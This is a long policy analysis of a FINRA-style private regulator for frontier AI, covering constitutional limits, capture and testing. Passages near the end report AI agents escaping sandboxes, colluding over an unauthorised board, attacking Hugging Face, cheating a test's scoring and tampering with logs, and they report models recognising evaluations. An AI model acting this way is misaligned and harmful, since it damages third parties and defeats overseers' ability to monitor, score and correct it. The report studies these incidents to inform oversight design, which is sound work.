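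Six months earlier, the Sixth Circuit had upheld the same powers in *State of Oklahoma v. United States*. It reasoned that the commission controls the rules for HISA's investigations and can decide every penalty afresh, so HISA "lacks the final say", as Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton put it (Bloomberg Law, *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional*, 2025). The Eighth Circuit had reached the same result in 2024.

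The Department of Justice defends HISA with an example about riding crops. HISA watches a video of a race and decides that a jockey struck a horse too often. The commission then watches the same video and reaches its own decision, so HISA has in effect only made a recommendation. The department argues that one lawful use of this kind is enough to save the statute, because the challengers claim that its enforcement provisions are invalid in every case.

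The example is apt, but it omits when penalties take effect. HISA's penalties normally apply during an appeal, so the jockey may be serving a suspension while the commission watches the video. The argument would also be of limited use to an AI regulator, because it protects a statute from a general challenge but still lets each company challenge its own penalty, which any large AI developer could afford to do.

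The Fifth Circuit put its ruling on hold, so HISA still operates in Texas and Mississippi, though Louisiana has barred it separately. In August 2026 the government and HISA asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Oklahoma and other challengers had already asked it to reverse the Sixth Circuit. Until the Supreme Court settles the disagreement, Congress would have to design an AI regulator without knowing which view will prevail. A developer with offices in Texas could probably bring its challenge in the Fifth Circuit, which takes the stricter view.

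That court did not say that FINRA's enforcement is also unlawful. It pointed out that the SEC has powers over FINRA that the Federal Trade Commission lacks over HISA. The SEC can enforce the rules itself, remove FINRA's directors and cancel its registration. An AI statute should give the supervising agency all three powers. They would slow regulation only slightly, because the agency would rarely need them.

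### Whether review must come before the penalty

In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm through a fast-track procedure until the SEC had reviewed the merits. The court found that the firm would probably win its claim that FINRA had to wait for that review. Expulsion could destroy the firm before any government official had looked at the case, so a later victory might be worthless. The ruling was preliminary and narrow, and FINRA could still hold its hearing.

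The cases suggest that the government must be able to change any of a private AI regulator's rules and decide any penalty afresh. For a fine, review after payment should usually be enough, because the overseeing agency can order the regulator to return the money, although the Fifth Circuit might object even to reviewing fines afterward. If a penalty could ruin a business before the review ends, the agency must review it before it takes effect.

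A suspended AI model probably belongs in the second group, because it could be obsolete by the time its developer won an appeal. A court could easily find that harm serious enough, even though the developer would survive, unlike a small brokerage that has lost its licence to trade.

Refusing to certify a new model raises a problem that did not arise in *Alpine*. A court can pause an expulsion, and the broker then carries on trading. An uncertified model has never been on the market, so pausing the refusal would not let anyone use it. Congress could solve this in two ways:

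- the private body tests the model and makes a recommendation, and the agency issues or refuses the certificate;
- the private body decides, but its refusal lapses after a short period, such as ten days, unless the agency confirms it.

The first is legally safer because an official makes every decision that binds a company. It would be impractical in horse racing, where HISA had listed 3,307 enforcement rulings by June 2026. An AI body with a dozen members would make far fewer serious decisions, so an agency could consider each in advance. But the agency would need enough experts to be able to disagree with the private body occasionally. If it approved every decision, a company could argue that the private body was really in charge.

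### Frazier's case for dividing the regulator

Frazier accepts much of the case for private expertise. In the abstract of his longer paper, which appeared in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he writes that the government has limited knowledge of AI and that its procedures move too slowly. He adds that other countries might trust an independent evaluator more than one run by the American government alone.

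Frazier objects that the legal remedy, agency supervision, undermines the reason for using a private body. A loosely supervised body uses public power without answering to the public, but close supervision brings the approvals, appeals and delays that the body was supposed to avoid. He expects an AI regulator with broad powers to attract ever closer supervision, as FINRA's predecessors did.

He would therefore have private bodies do research, write standards, test models and audit companies. A government agency would make the decisions that force a company to disclose something, punish it or keep its model off the market, or would at least promptly review the private bodies' decisions on these matters before they took effect. He would also have several private bodies instead of one. A body for hacking risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency and a body for biological risks to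 the health department, while CAISI would decide which models the system covers and set minimum testing standards.

Dividing the powers is good advice, and it follows closely from *Alpine* and the horse-racing cases. Thomas already divides them in part by leaving the heaviest penalties to the supervising agency, so the two plans differ less than they appear to. Frazier's concern about delay is only partly right, since most of the delay in FINRA's day-trading rule came before the SEC received it. Congress could set much shorter deadlines for an agency that reviews a few AI models a year, and Frazier recommends fixed deadlines.

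The plan for several bodies is less convincing. A general-purpose model can help with both hacking and biology, so its developer might need approval from two or three bodies with different procedures. No existing department is obviously responsible for the danger that a model escapes its developer's control. Frazier also acknowledges that companies might try to get their models assigned to the most lenient body. A single regulator would avoid these problems, and the nondelegation cases do not require more than one.

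Supporters of a FINRA for AI have answered the legal objection by proposing to start with a voluntary body. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* suggests building the testing system first and calls compulsory participation "the constitutional hinge". Its principle, "delegate expertise, not sovereignty", is close to Frazier's view.

A voluntary body avoids most of the nondelegation problem because it uses no government power. However, *Governing AI Without Agencies*, which favours self-regulation, identifies antitrust law as the main limit on it. If the largest developers agree to keep a product off the market or refuse to deal with a company that lacks their certificate, they may be breaking the law that forbids competitors to combine against a rival. Congress can grant an exemption, but a voluntary body set up without Congress would not automatically have one.

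### Who appoints the board

The Constitution's Appointments Clause controls how people become "officers of the United States". The president nominates senior officers and the Senate confirms them. Congress may let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint less senior ones. The Supreme Court defines an officer as someone who holds a continuing position and uses significant authority under federal law.

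FINRA's governors do not go through any of these procedures. Morgan argues that they should, because FINRA enforces federal law and works as the SEC's "sidekick". The Washington Legal Foundation made the same argument in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. In its view, the procedures make the president and Congress share responsibility for choosing powerful officials, and Congress cannot avoid the procedures by giving those officials' work to a corporation. If this argument is right, a FINRA for AI would be unconstitutional from the start, however closely an agency supervised it.

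The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, has argued much the same about HISA. Its *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* says that courts should look at a body's power and ignore its legal form. Otherwise the government could set up a private corporation and let it censor people or punish them without a fair hearing.

The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument in the same decision that held HISA's enforcement powers unconstitutional. It relied on *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), a case about Amtrak. Under *Lebron*, a corporation counts as part of the government if the government created it by a special law, to pursue public goals, and keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. HISA's founders incorporated it privately in Delaware, and no government official appoints its directors.

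Cato is right that a test based on form is easy to evade, since HISA became a corporation only weeks before Congress gave it national powers. But the nondelegation doctrine already prevents the worst abuses Cato describes, because it requires an agency to control what the private body does. If the agency approves every rule and decides every serious penalty, the directors are advising it, and it is hard to say that they have significant authority of their own. Cato replies that HISA's rules bind people until the commission changes them, but the Department of Justice points out that no rule takes effect until the commission approves it.

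Accepting Morgan's conclusion would end a system that covers more than 3,000 brokerage firms, which judges are usually reluctant to do. They may be less reluctant now, because in June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled a 91-year-old precedent that protected independent agencies. One of the HISA challengers, Gulf Coast Racing, has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the Appointments Clause applies. Supreme Court Report, a website that forecasts which cases the justices will take, estimated in September that the request had a 28 per cent chance of being granted, about seven times the average.

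Thomas's plan gives Congress a part in choosing the first independent governors and the supervising agency a veto over later ones. The body would probably still be private under *Lebron*, because the government would not have permanent power to appoint a majority of the governors. But each additional power the government has over the board weakens that conclusion. Congress's safest option would be to recognise an existing corporation, as it did with HISA.

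### Whether a private board escapes the president

Congress could remove the objection about appointments by having the agency appoint the board. The Supreme Court accepted this method of appointment in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010). Congress had created the accounting board in 2002 to regulate the firms that audit public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appointed the board's members and could dismiss them only for serious misconduct. The Court assumed that the president could dismiss SEC members only for good cause.

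The Court upheld the appointments but held that two layers of protection against dismissal left the president with too little control. It struck down the board members' protection and let the board continue its work. The members of an AI regulator built this way would therefore be properly appointed but could not be very independent of the White House.

*Trump v. Slaughter* removed most of the independence that federal agencies still had. The case arose after Trump dismissed the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress may not limit the president's ability to dismiss the heads of agencies that use executive power, as Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* explains. A public AI regulator would write binding rules, bring lawsuits and decide cases, and the Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future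 of For-Cause Removal Protections*, expects the ruling to cover most commissions that do all three.

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that some offices do not involve executive power, and named the courts and the Federal Reserve as examples, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). A body that licenses products and punishes companies looks far more like the Federal Trade Commission than a central bank, so Congress should not count on an exception for an AI regulator.

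Thomas sees this as a reason to prefer a private board, whose members the president cannot dismiss. The advantage is real but limited. If the board found that a model made by one of the president's allies was too dangerous to release, the president could still tell the head of the supervising agency to reverse the decision, and dismiss that person for refusing. Making the board's decision final would prevent this, but the private nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress from doing so.

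A private board would still make interference more visible. Its engineers would keep their jobs, and if the statute required the board to publish its findings, the agency would have to overrule the board in public. That might deter a president, but only one who worries about political backlash.

Somin (2026), in *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality*, also raises the possibility that an entire agency is now unlawful if Congress created it only because it would be independent. This would matter a great deal to a private regulator that depends on the SEC. The usual answer is to remove the unlawful protection and keep the rest, as the Court did in *Free Enterprise Fund*. An AI statute could avoid the question by putting the supervisor inside the Commerce Department, as Thomas proposes, and by not promising independence that the courts will no longer enforce.

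### Fines and the right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many civil cases in federal court. The SEC used to fine people for fraud after hearings before its own judges, and it fined George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, $300,000 this way. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) the Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury. The fine was meant to punish, traditionally a job for the courts, and the charge closely resembled fraud under the common law, the body of law that judges developed over centuries.

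The Court did not forbid all agency fines. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977) it had allowed officials to fine employers without a jury for breaking workplace safety rules, because Congress had created duties that did not exist in common law. An AI regulator's fine for skipping a required hacking test looks more like those workplace fines, but a fine for lying to customers about a test result looks more like a fraud case, and the company could probably demand a jury.

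A private body might argue that the Seventh Amendment does not apply to it, or that members waived their jury right when they joined. FINRA's position is uncertain enough that *Between Contract and Command* (2026) treats the jury right as a separate limit on its powers. The waiver argument is weaker if companies have no choice about joining. People whom HISA has punished are already making this point, since nobody can race without accepting its procedures. FBT Gibbons reports that courts have not yet decided whether such consent is voluntary.

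The simplest remedy is to have the supervising agency sue in federal court for any large fine. That would be slow, but it need not leave the public exposed in the meantime. *Jarkesy* concerned a penalty meant to punish, and refusing a certificate or ordering a company to fix a safeguard prevents harm without taking money as punishment. The agency could take either step within days, while the suit over the fine went to a jury trial.

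### Whether releasing a model is protected speech

A private regulator and a government licence face the same objection under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. If releasing a model is speech, a rule that requires permission beforehand is a "prior restraint", and courts treat prior restraints with great suspicion.

Nobody knows whether it counts as speech. The best-known precedent involves Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who needed a licence under export rules to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he wrote in the 1990s. A federal court ruled in 1996 that the program's source code, the version people write and read, was speech. An appeals panel also ruled for Bernstein in 1999, but did not extend its reasoning to object code, the version only machines use. The appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before it could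 do so.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes from such cases that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Weights are long lists of numbers that a computer uses to run the model, and a person could learn almost nothing by reading them. The conclusion seems right for the weights alone, but a developer could reply that the weights exist to produce language, and that withholding them from the public also withholds everything people might write with them.

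Even if a court treated the weights as speech, the government could still regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the law was aimed at what the program did. That reasoning fits well with a rule against releasing models that can hack into a bank, but less well with a rule about biological weapons, because the danger there lies in the information the model gives its user.

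Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections without waiting for the courts to decide. That is sensible because the protections are not very burdensome. The main precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which a cinema owner had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court did not forbid states to review films in advance, but it required three safeguards:

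- the censor must decide within a short, fixed period;
- a censor who wants to ban the film must go to court and prove that the ban is justified;
- the court must decide quickly.

Licensing rules also need standards clear enough to prevent officials from favouring some applicants over others. In 2002 the Court required only clear standards and access to a court for a permit system covering events in Chicago's parks, because the system did not regulate what people said there. A licensing rule for AI might qualify for this lighter treatment if its tests measured only dangerous abilities, but Congress could not be sure of that, and the *Freedman* safeguards would require little more.

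A compulsory version of the June 2026 framework would fail on several of these points, because its criteria are secret and developers cannot appeal. The existing framework avoids the problem only because it is officially voluntary.

Restrictions on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend in court than restrictions on releasing models. Mark and Scher expect a court to treat a ban on publication as a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by proving a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. A regulator should therefore control the release of models but not the publication of papers about them.

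### "No release until the body certifies the model"

Suppose Congress passed a statute whose only operative provision barred developers from releasing a covered frontier model until a private AI body certified it. A developer whose model failed certification would have several good arguments in court, but Congress could answer most of them by adding a few provisions.

| Objection | Weakness of the one-sentence statute | Provision that would probably cure it |
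|---|---|---|
| Private nondelegation | The body has the last word on the tests and on each model | The agency adopts the tests and decides on each certificate |
| Appointments | The directors look like officers whom no official appointed | The same, because the directors would then only advise |
| Jury trial | A fine for releasing an uncertified model may need a jury | The agency sues for large fines in federal court |
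| Free speech | There is no deadline, standard or appeal | Published standards, a deadline and quick court review |

Under these provisions, if a developer submitted a model on 1 March, the private body would test it and send the agency a recommendation by 21 March, and the agency would decide by 31 March. If the agency refused approval, it would have until 7 April to ask a court to keep the model off the market, and would have to show the court why. If either the private body or the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model unless the agency used a separate emergency power.

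Mark and Scher add that the statute should say what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. For instance, Congress could require that any model that passes the published tests receive a certificate. Officials could not then withhold the certificate for unrelated reasons, such as a dispute over a military contract.

This version would have a good chance of surviving in any appeals court, although Morgan and Cato would probably still object to the board. It is also no longer much like FINRA, because an official makes each important decision and the private body serves as an expert laboratory for a licensing agency. Congress could give the private body more power than this, but whether that survived would depend on how the Supreme Court resolves the HISA cases.

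An executive order containing the same sentence would fail before a court reached any of these objections. The president would be making a rule for private companies without statutory authority, as Truman did with the steel mills. The president also cannot give a private body a power the president lacks. *Slaughter* does not change this, because it gives the president more control over officials without expanding their statutory powers.

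The president would have to find the authority in an existing law. The Defense Production Act supports demands for information. Export controls restrict foreign access but not a release to Americans. Mark and Scher think emergency powers might justify restrictions in a true emergency, but the main emergency statute for economic measures concerns foreign transactions. The Supreme Court also read that statute narrowly in February 2026, ruling 6–3 that it did not allow Trump's worldwide tariffs, according to *What's Racing Through Washington* (2026), a newsletter of the horse-racing association NTRA.

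The president could still tell federal agencies not to buy uncertified models, within the limits of procurement law, but this would not stop a developer that sold nothing to the government from releasing one.

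## Whether the finance model suits AI, July to December 2026

A private AI regulator could satisfy the courts and still regulate badly. FINRA developed in an industry unlike frontier AI, with several thousand firms that sell familiar products. After Hassabis published his essay in July 2026, even some supporters of his idea warned against copying FINRA too closely.

### A handful of developers instead of thousands of brokers

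FINRA can expel a firm without much disruption, because the firm's customers can choose from more than 3,000 other brokers. If an AI regulator barred one of the four or five largest developers, the hospitals, banks and government agencies that had built their work around its systems could lose them. Both the regulator and the developer would know this, so the most severe penalty would be hardest to use against the most important developers.

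Having few members also makes a regulator more dependent on each one. If every member paid the same fee, FINRA would lose about 0.03 per cent of its fees when a broker left, while a regulator with twelve AI developers as members would lose more than 8 per cent when one left. Thomas's levy on computing is partly meant to avoid this. The Washington Examiner article that supports a FINRA for AI accepts that capture is a bigger danger with a handful of members. It proposes that members should not decide who has to join, and that any compulsory scheme should end after five years unless Congress renews it.

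A small industry is easier to watch, however. An AI regulator could keep inspectors at every member company year-round, which would be impractical with thousands of brokers. INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, may be a better model. *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), a Los Angeles Times opinion article by a member of INPO's advisory board, distinguishes the regulatory job of learning about new risks from that of imposing rules and penalties. INPO does only the first. The article attributes INPO's success to expert reviewers from the industry, and companies' self-regulation partly to their fear that the government will otherwise step in. It expresses doubt that the American government can still make that threat credible.

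That doubt is hard to reconcile with June 2026, when the Commerce Department took Anthropic's best models off the market in one evening. The threat was credible enough, but companies could not predict what would trigger it. A nuclear operator could expect to avoid government intervention by running its plants well, whereas Anthropic lost Fable 5 even though it had let government testers examine the model's safeguards before launch.

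FINRA's examiners also have a much clearer idea of what they are looking for than testers of AI models do. A broker who churns an account leaves a record of trades and commissions, which an examiner can compare with what the customer wanted. Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, say there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Benchmarks stop being useful once most models score near the top, and testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are. Two of the three know government testing well, as Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser.

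The harms also differ. A dishonest broker's customers mostly lose money, which the broker can sometimes pay back. A developer could also pay for many of the harms that AI causes, such as a fraud or a break-in at one company, but nobody could compensate the victims of an engineered epidemic. To prevent the worst harms, a regulator has to judge the product before anyone uses it. FINRA has little experience of that, because it decides which firms and people may deal with customers rather than whether the shares they sell are good investments.

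### FINRA's record and the danger of capture

Kahn collects some of the evidence that FINRA is too lenient. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerage firms "restricted" to warn investors, but it applied the label to no firms in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities disputes, examined public records of customer complaints, regulatory trouble and links to expelled firms. It found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label.

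Thirteen firms are only about 0.4 per cent of FINRA's current membership, but the label was meant for a small minority of firms. FINRA may have known things about the 13 that are not in public records. Even so, labelling no firms is hard to defend.

Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, has said that its fines are too low. He says some large brokers find it cheaper to pay a multimillion-dollar fine now and then than to comply. FINRA's fines for 2025 averaged about $24,000 per member firm, although most of that money presumably came from a few large cases. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it, and whistleblowers say it does little about problem brokers at major firms such as JPMorgan Chase. Bennett's criticism carries the most weight because he ran FINRA's enforcement department.

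Outsiders also exposed the conduct of the Nasdaq dealers in 1994, which NASD had failed to police. Like SLCG, they could do this because they had data on the industry. Outsiders would find it much harder to check an AI regulator, whose most important findings might be trade secrets or classified. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has produced information that was a national security asset, and that an AI body's examinations soon would. They propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details of dangerous abilities. The public ratings would matter most for detecting capture, since a researcher could at least notice if one company's models always passed.

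None of this evidence compares FINRA with a government agency doing the same job, so it cannot show that private regulators are worse than public ones. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) draws on the history of finance to argue that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow part in overseeing AI but cannot replace public oversight. Steele, writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

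The 2008 crisis supports part of this argument. Nguyen and colleagues see the credit rating agencies, which depended on the banks' fees, as the closest analogy to evaluators paid by AI companies. But government agencies supervised the largest American banks and did not prevent the crisis either. The crisis is therefore a better argument for having more than one kind of supervisor than for trusting government supervisors.

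Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argues in *Slippery slop* that the oversight schemes Meta began to set up around 2018 served mainly to keep the government away. Jury trials later revealed that the company had hidden evidence that its products seriously harmed children. This is a good reason to distrust voluntary self-regulation, but a weaker argument against a body like FINRA, because no government agency approved the rules of Meta's schemes or could punish Meta for breaking them.

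Supporters of an SRO reply that any kind of regulator can be captured. In the post introducing his April proposal, *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, Thomas argued that technology companies already influence AI policy through opaque lobbying, and that an SRO would replace this with a formal, public process. But a company with a seat on the SRO's board could still lobby the supervising agency in private.

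The supporters have a stronger case on expertise. A government agency cannot pay what AI companies pay, and politics can make recruitment even harder. According to Kahn, the administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic. Applying that standard to all staff would exclude many of the people who know how to build a frontier model. The Los Angeles Times article says that review by people who do not know what to look for can be worse than no review. It says that companies probably would not lend their best staff to a reviewing body, but that enough top engineers probably care about safety to join one that paid well.

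Public regulation has advantages that an SRO cannot match by paying good salaries. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) want Congress to create an expert agency that would require safety testing and also deal with competition and data protection. They accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary now, but call them "wholly incomplete". They are right that an SRO for frontier developers would not address most of those problems, but their agency would still have to recruit the same scarce engineers.

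Nguyen and colleagues propose a compromise in which money from outside the industry would pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested", AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and independent institutions would run the tests. For example, RAND, which does classified research for the government, could run them together with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. Scholarships and protected careers would bring in new testers, and conflict-of-interest rules would discourage them from treating the work as a step towards a job at a developer.

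This protects the part of the system where capture would do the most damage, because a weak definition of "safe" would weaken every later test. But the plan needs a source of neutral funding, and Congress has given even CAISI very little money. Frazier suggests a cheaper protection that could work with almost any design, in which evaluators would audit one another and the public would see how well each performed.

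### What a 30-day test can establish

Both the June 2026 order and Hassabis's proposal allow up to 30 days for testing before release. If testers get a model to break into a realistic practice network in that time, they have shown that it can, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't.

If a model could complete a certain attack once in every hundred attempts, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of failing 300 test attempts in a row, and testers might then conclude that it was harmless. A criminal who ran it 1,000 times could expect about ten successes, or more with better tools or instructions than the testers had.

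The value of a month of testing also depends on how much access the developer gives the testers. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), which adapts bank regulation to AI, proposes multiplying each tester's hours by one number for independence and another for access. Full access to a model's weights counts as 1 and ordinary customer access as 0.2, though Mehta calls these values placeholders. Ten fully independent testers working eight hours a day for 30 days would put in 2,400 hours, which would count as 480 if they had only customer access.

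Models now often recognise tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time when the UK AI Security Institute tested it. Good behaviour during a review is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave afterwards.

Developers also keep updating models, safeguards and the tools that models can use, so a certificate may soon describe a product that customers no longer have. Nguyen and colleagues would certify a company's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of one model on one date, and would describe early results as provisional. That is sensible for routine supervision, but an official deciding whether an alarming model may go on sale next week still needs a test of that model.

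The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes oversight as auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A 30-day review covers only the audit before deployment. It is still worth having, because a month should be long enough to discover a capability as striking as Mythos's ability to find software flaws, and to warn the people who need to fix those flaws.

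### Models inside the company and the Hugging Face break-in

A check at release also misses what developers do with models before they sell them, or with models they never sell. Mehta notes that companies often use a new model internally first, that they use the most capable versions internally, and that few rules apply to this use.

In July 2026 OpenAI described an unreleased model it had been testing internally. Kahn reports that the model spent an hour getting out of its restricted environment to post a result on a public website, as one of its conflicting instructions required. OpenAI paused the model's deployment and developed new safeguards.

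A far more serious case took place the same month, when OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on many AI agents, each in its own sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be isolated. The agents found a message board that they could all use, although nobody had authorised it, and coordinated a several-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring the test. A summary with the same title (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that within four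 hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

No agent alerted a researcher. The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* reports that OpenAI did not notice the attack until another AI company, one of the targets, had begun tracking it.

Pre-release review could not have prevented this, because the attack happened during an internal test. Thomas would require even internal models to pass safety tests before a company used them, but that rule might not have prevented it either, since the agents did the damage while OpenAI was testing them. A regulator would need standards for the tests themselves, such as how well a company must isolate the agents and who must watch them.

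**Inspection of internal use** would have had the best chance of preventing the attack. An inspector who visited in June could have asked how OpenAI would know if its agents began talking to one another. A yearly visit could easily miss a fault that lasted a few weeks, but it should reveal that a monitoring system was missing or inadequate. Thomas's audits and OpenAI's certified assessors would cover internal models, and Anthropic's outside evaluators would see a developer's most capable ones. Nguyen and colleagues would put access to internal systems and the companies' funding in the same multi-year agreements, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

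Google's yearly audits would have helped only if OpenAI's published framework had covered tests of this kind. Hassabis's proposal focuses on models about to go on sale, so it would probably have missed the danger. The National Law Review article suggests borrowing another rule from finance, where firms have long had to name a supervisor for each automated system they deploy. This rule would at least have made one person responsible for knowing what the agents were doing.

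**Incident reporting** could not have stopped the attack, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. It would mainly have helped other developers, who could have checked their own tests for the same weakness. OpenAI's framework would build on the reporting duties in the California and New York laws. Mehta would send reports to a government clearinghouse, which would pass them to experts independent of the developer. Those experts would already have agreed what to do, such as cutting off a system's network access.

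**Suspension** would have been useful mainly afterwards, to stop similar tests until OpenAI had repaired its safeguards. Anthropic's and Thomas's plans both include the power to suspend, and Thomas's seems to extend it to models deployed inside the company. OpenAI's plan does not include it. A body that could only refuse market access could not have stopped such tests, because they do not require market access.

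The incident also shows the value of a power to investigate. Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI chose which dates counted as the incident. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. METR has since called for deeper investigations to examine whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the planned repairs would work. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

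FINRA would not need an invitation to investigate, because a brokerage that refuses to cooperate can lose the right to trade. This power to compel cooperation may be the most useful thing an AI regulator could copy from finance. California has sued OpenAI over the attack, but a lawsuit is a slow way to find out what went wrong.

Mehta also proposes a measure of how much damage a misbehaving model could do. It multiplies the computing power used in training by two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the model's autonomy and one for how many systems and users it can reach. Companies would need stronger controls for models with higher scores. A highly autonomous model trained with 10^26 operations would score 10^26 if its reach matched the widest in the industry, but 10^24 if its reach were a hundredth of that.

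OpenAI's agents would presumably have had a low score before the attack, because their sandboxes were supposed to isolate them. Mehta partly anticipates this problem by setting a minimum value for the reach of any very capable model and recalculating the score when its reach changes. But the recalculation depends on somebody noticing the change, and nobody at OpenAI noticed it in July.

### Reaching foreign and open-weight models

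The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures put the model within one generation of the best American ones. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024. Lawfare reports that by 2026 they had about 61 per cent of usage among the top models. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so the figure probably overstates these models' share of all AI use, but an American regulator could hardly ignore them.

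Foreign companies could not easily join an SRO. Its examinations would include secret tests of models' cyber and biological abilities, and Thomas points out that foreign nationals could not get the necessary security clearances. He also thinks Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on American rules. He would instead regulate the American businesses that supply foreign models.

For closed foreign models, Thomas wants a law that bars cloud hosts, resellers and other American suppliers from offering a model until the SRO has certified the version they use. This should work well for a bank or a hospital, which buys AI through contracts and has lawyers. It would not stop a determined individual from using a service based abroad. Thomas accepts this, but argues that businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk. He is probably right about the use, but the claim about risk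 is more doubtful, because the rule would miss someone determined to attack a power grid or make a pathogen.

Open-weight models need a different arrangement, because their developers have no reason to apply for certification and anyone can run a copy. Thomas proposes that the supervising agency keep a public registry of open-weight models that have passed its tests. The government would pay for the first test. If a model failed, anyone who wanted to use it could add safeguards and pay for another test. Only registered models could be deployed in the United States. Whoever deployed one would have to declare, under penalty, that they had not retrained it to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous.

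A registry would save a hundred companies from each testing the same model, and it would give careful businesses a list they could trust. It would fail against people who download the weights and run them on a home computer or private server, since they need no host and would be unlikely to sign an honest declaration. Removing a model from the registry would not remove the copies they had downloaded. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights, so export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Cloud hosts are one such chokepoint.

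Governments could also restrict the companies that publish the weights. In July the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). That could make it harder for those companies to build their next models, but it would not stop Americans from downloading the current ones. The Chinese government was reportedly considering its own export restrictions, which could stop companies from publishing new weights at all. But Kahn reports that President Xi Jinping then presented China as a champion of open-source AI, which made such restrictions look less likely.

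Restrictions would also hinder defenders. Hugging Face said it had used a Chinese model to fight the July attack because the safeguards on American models interfered, according to a headline in Kahn's newsletter. Under a registry, a company in that position might have to wait for a test or break the law.

Google and Thomas both see mutual recognition as the long-term answer. Each country would test its own companies' models and accept the others' approvals, so the United States would not have to retest a British model. This could work between governments that trust each other and have competent testers. It would help little with Chinese models unless the United States were willing to accept the Chinese government's approvals. Even allies might disagree about whose tests were good enough while the science is unsettled.

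Nguyen and colleagues expect allies to hesitate before accepting the judgement of an American body funded by AI companies, and propose reserving seats on it for allied governments. Kahn is more hopeful, noting that many countries rely heavily on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions about medicines. Strict American tests for AI might become a world standard in the same way, especially if foreign developers had to pass them to reach American customers. But a government that built a dangerous model for its own armed forces would not need American customers, and none of these arrangements would apply to it.

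## The companies' own standards body and the White House accord, September to December 2026

Trump decided not to create an AI regulator while experts were arguing over how to design one. Two weaker arrangements emerged instead in September 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body without government supervision, and six companies signed an accord at the White House, each promising to monitor its own models.

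### The order that stalled in August

*US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* (Eastland and Cook) describes Bessent's July plan as an attempt to satisfy both banks that feared cyberattacks and developers who disliked the improvised controls of June. *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, in The Information, reports that officials then circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that make state-of-the-art models. Its sources were two people who had seen a draft. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) calls the planned body a public-private organisation to supervise the release of models.

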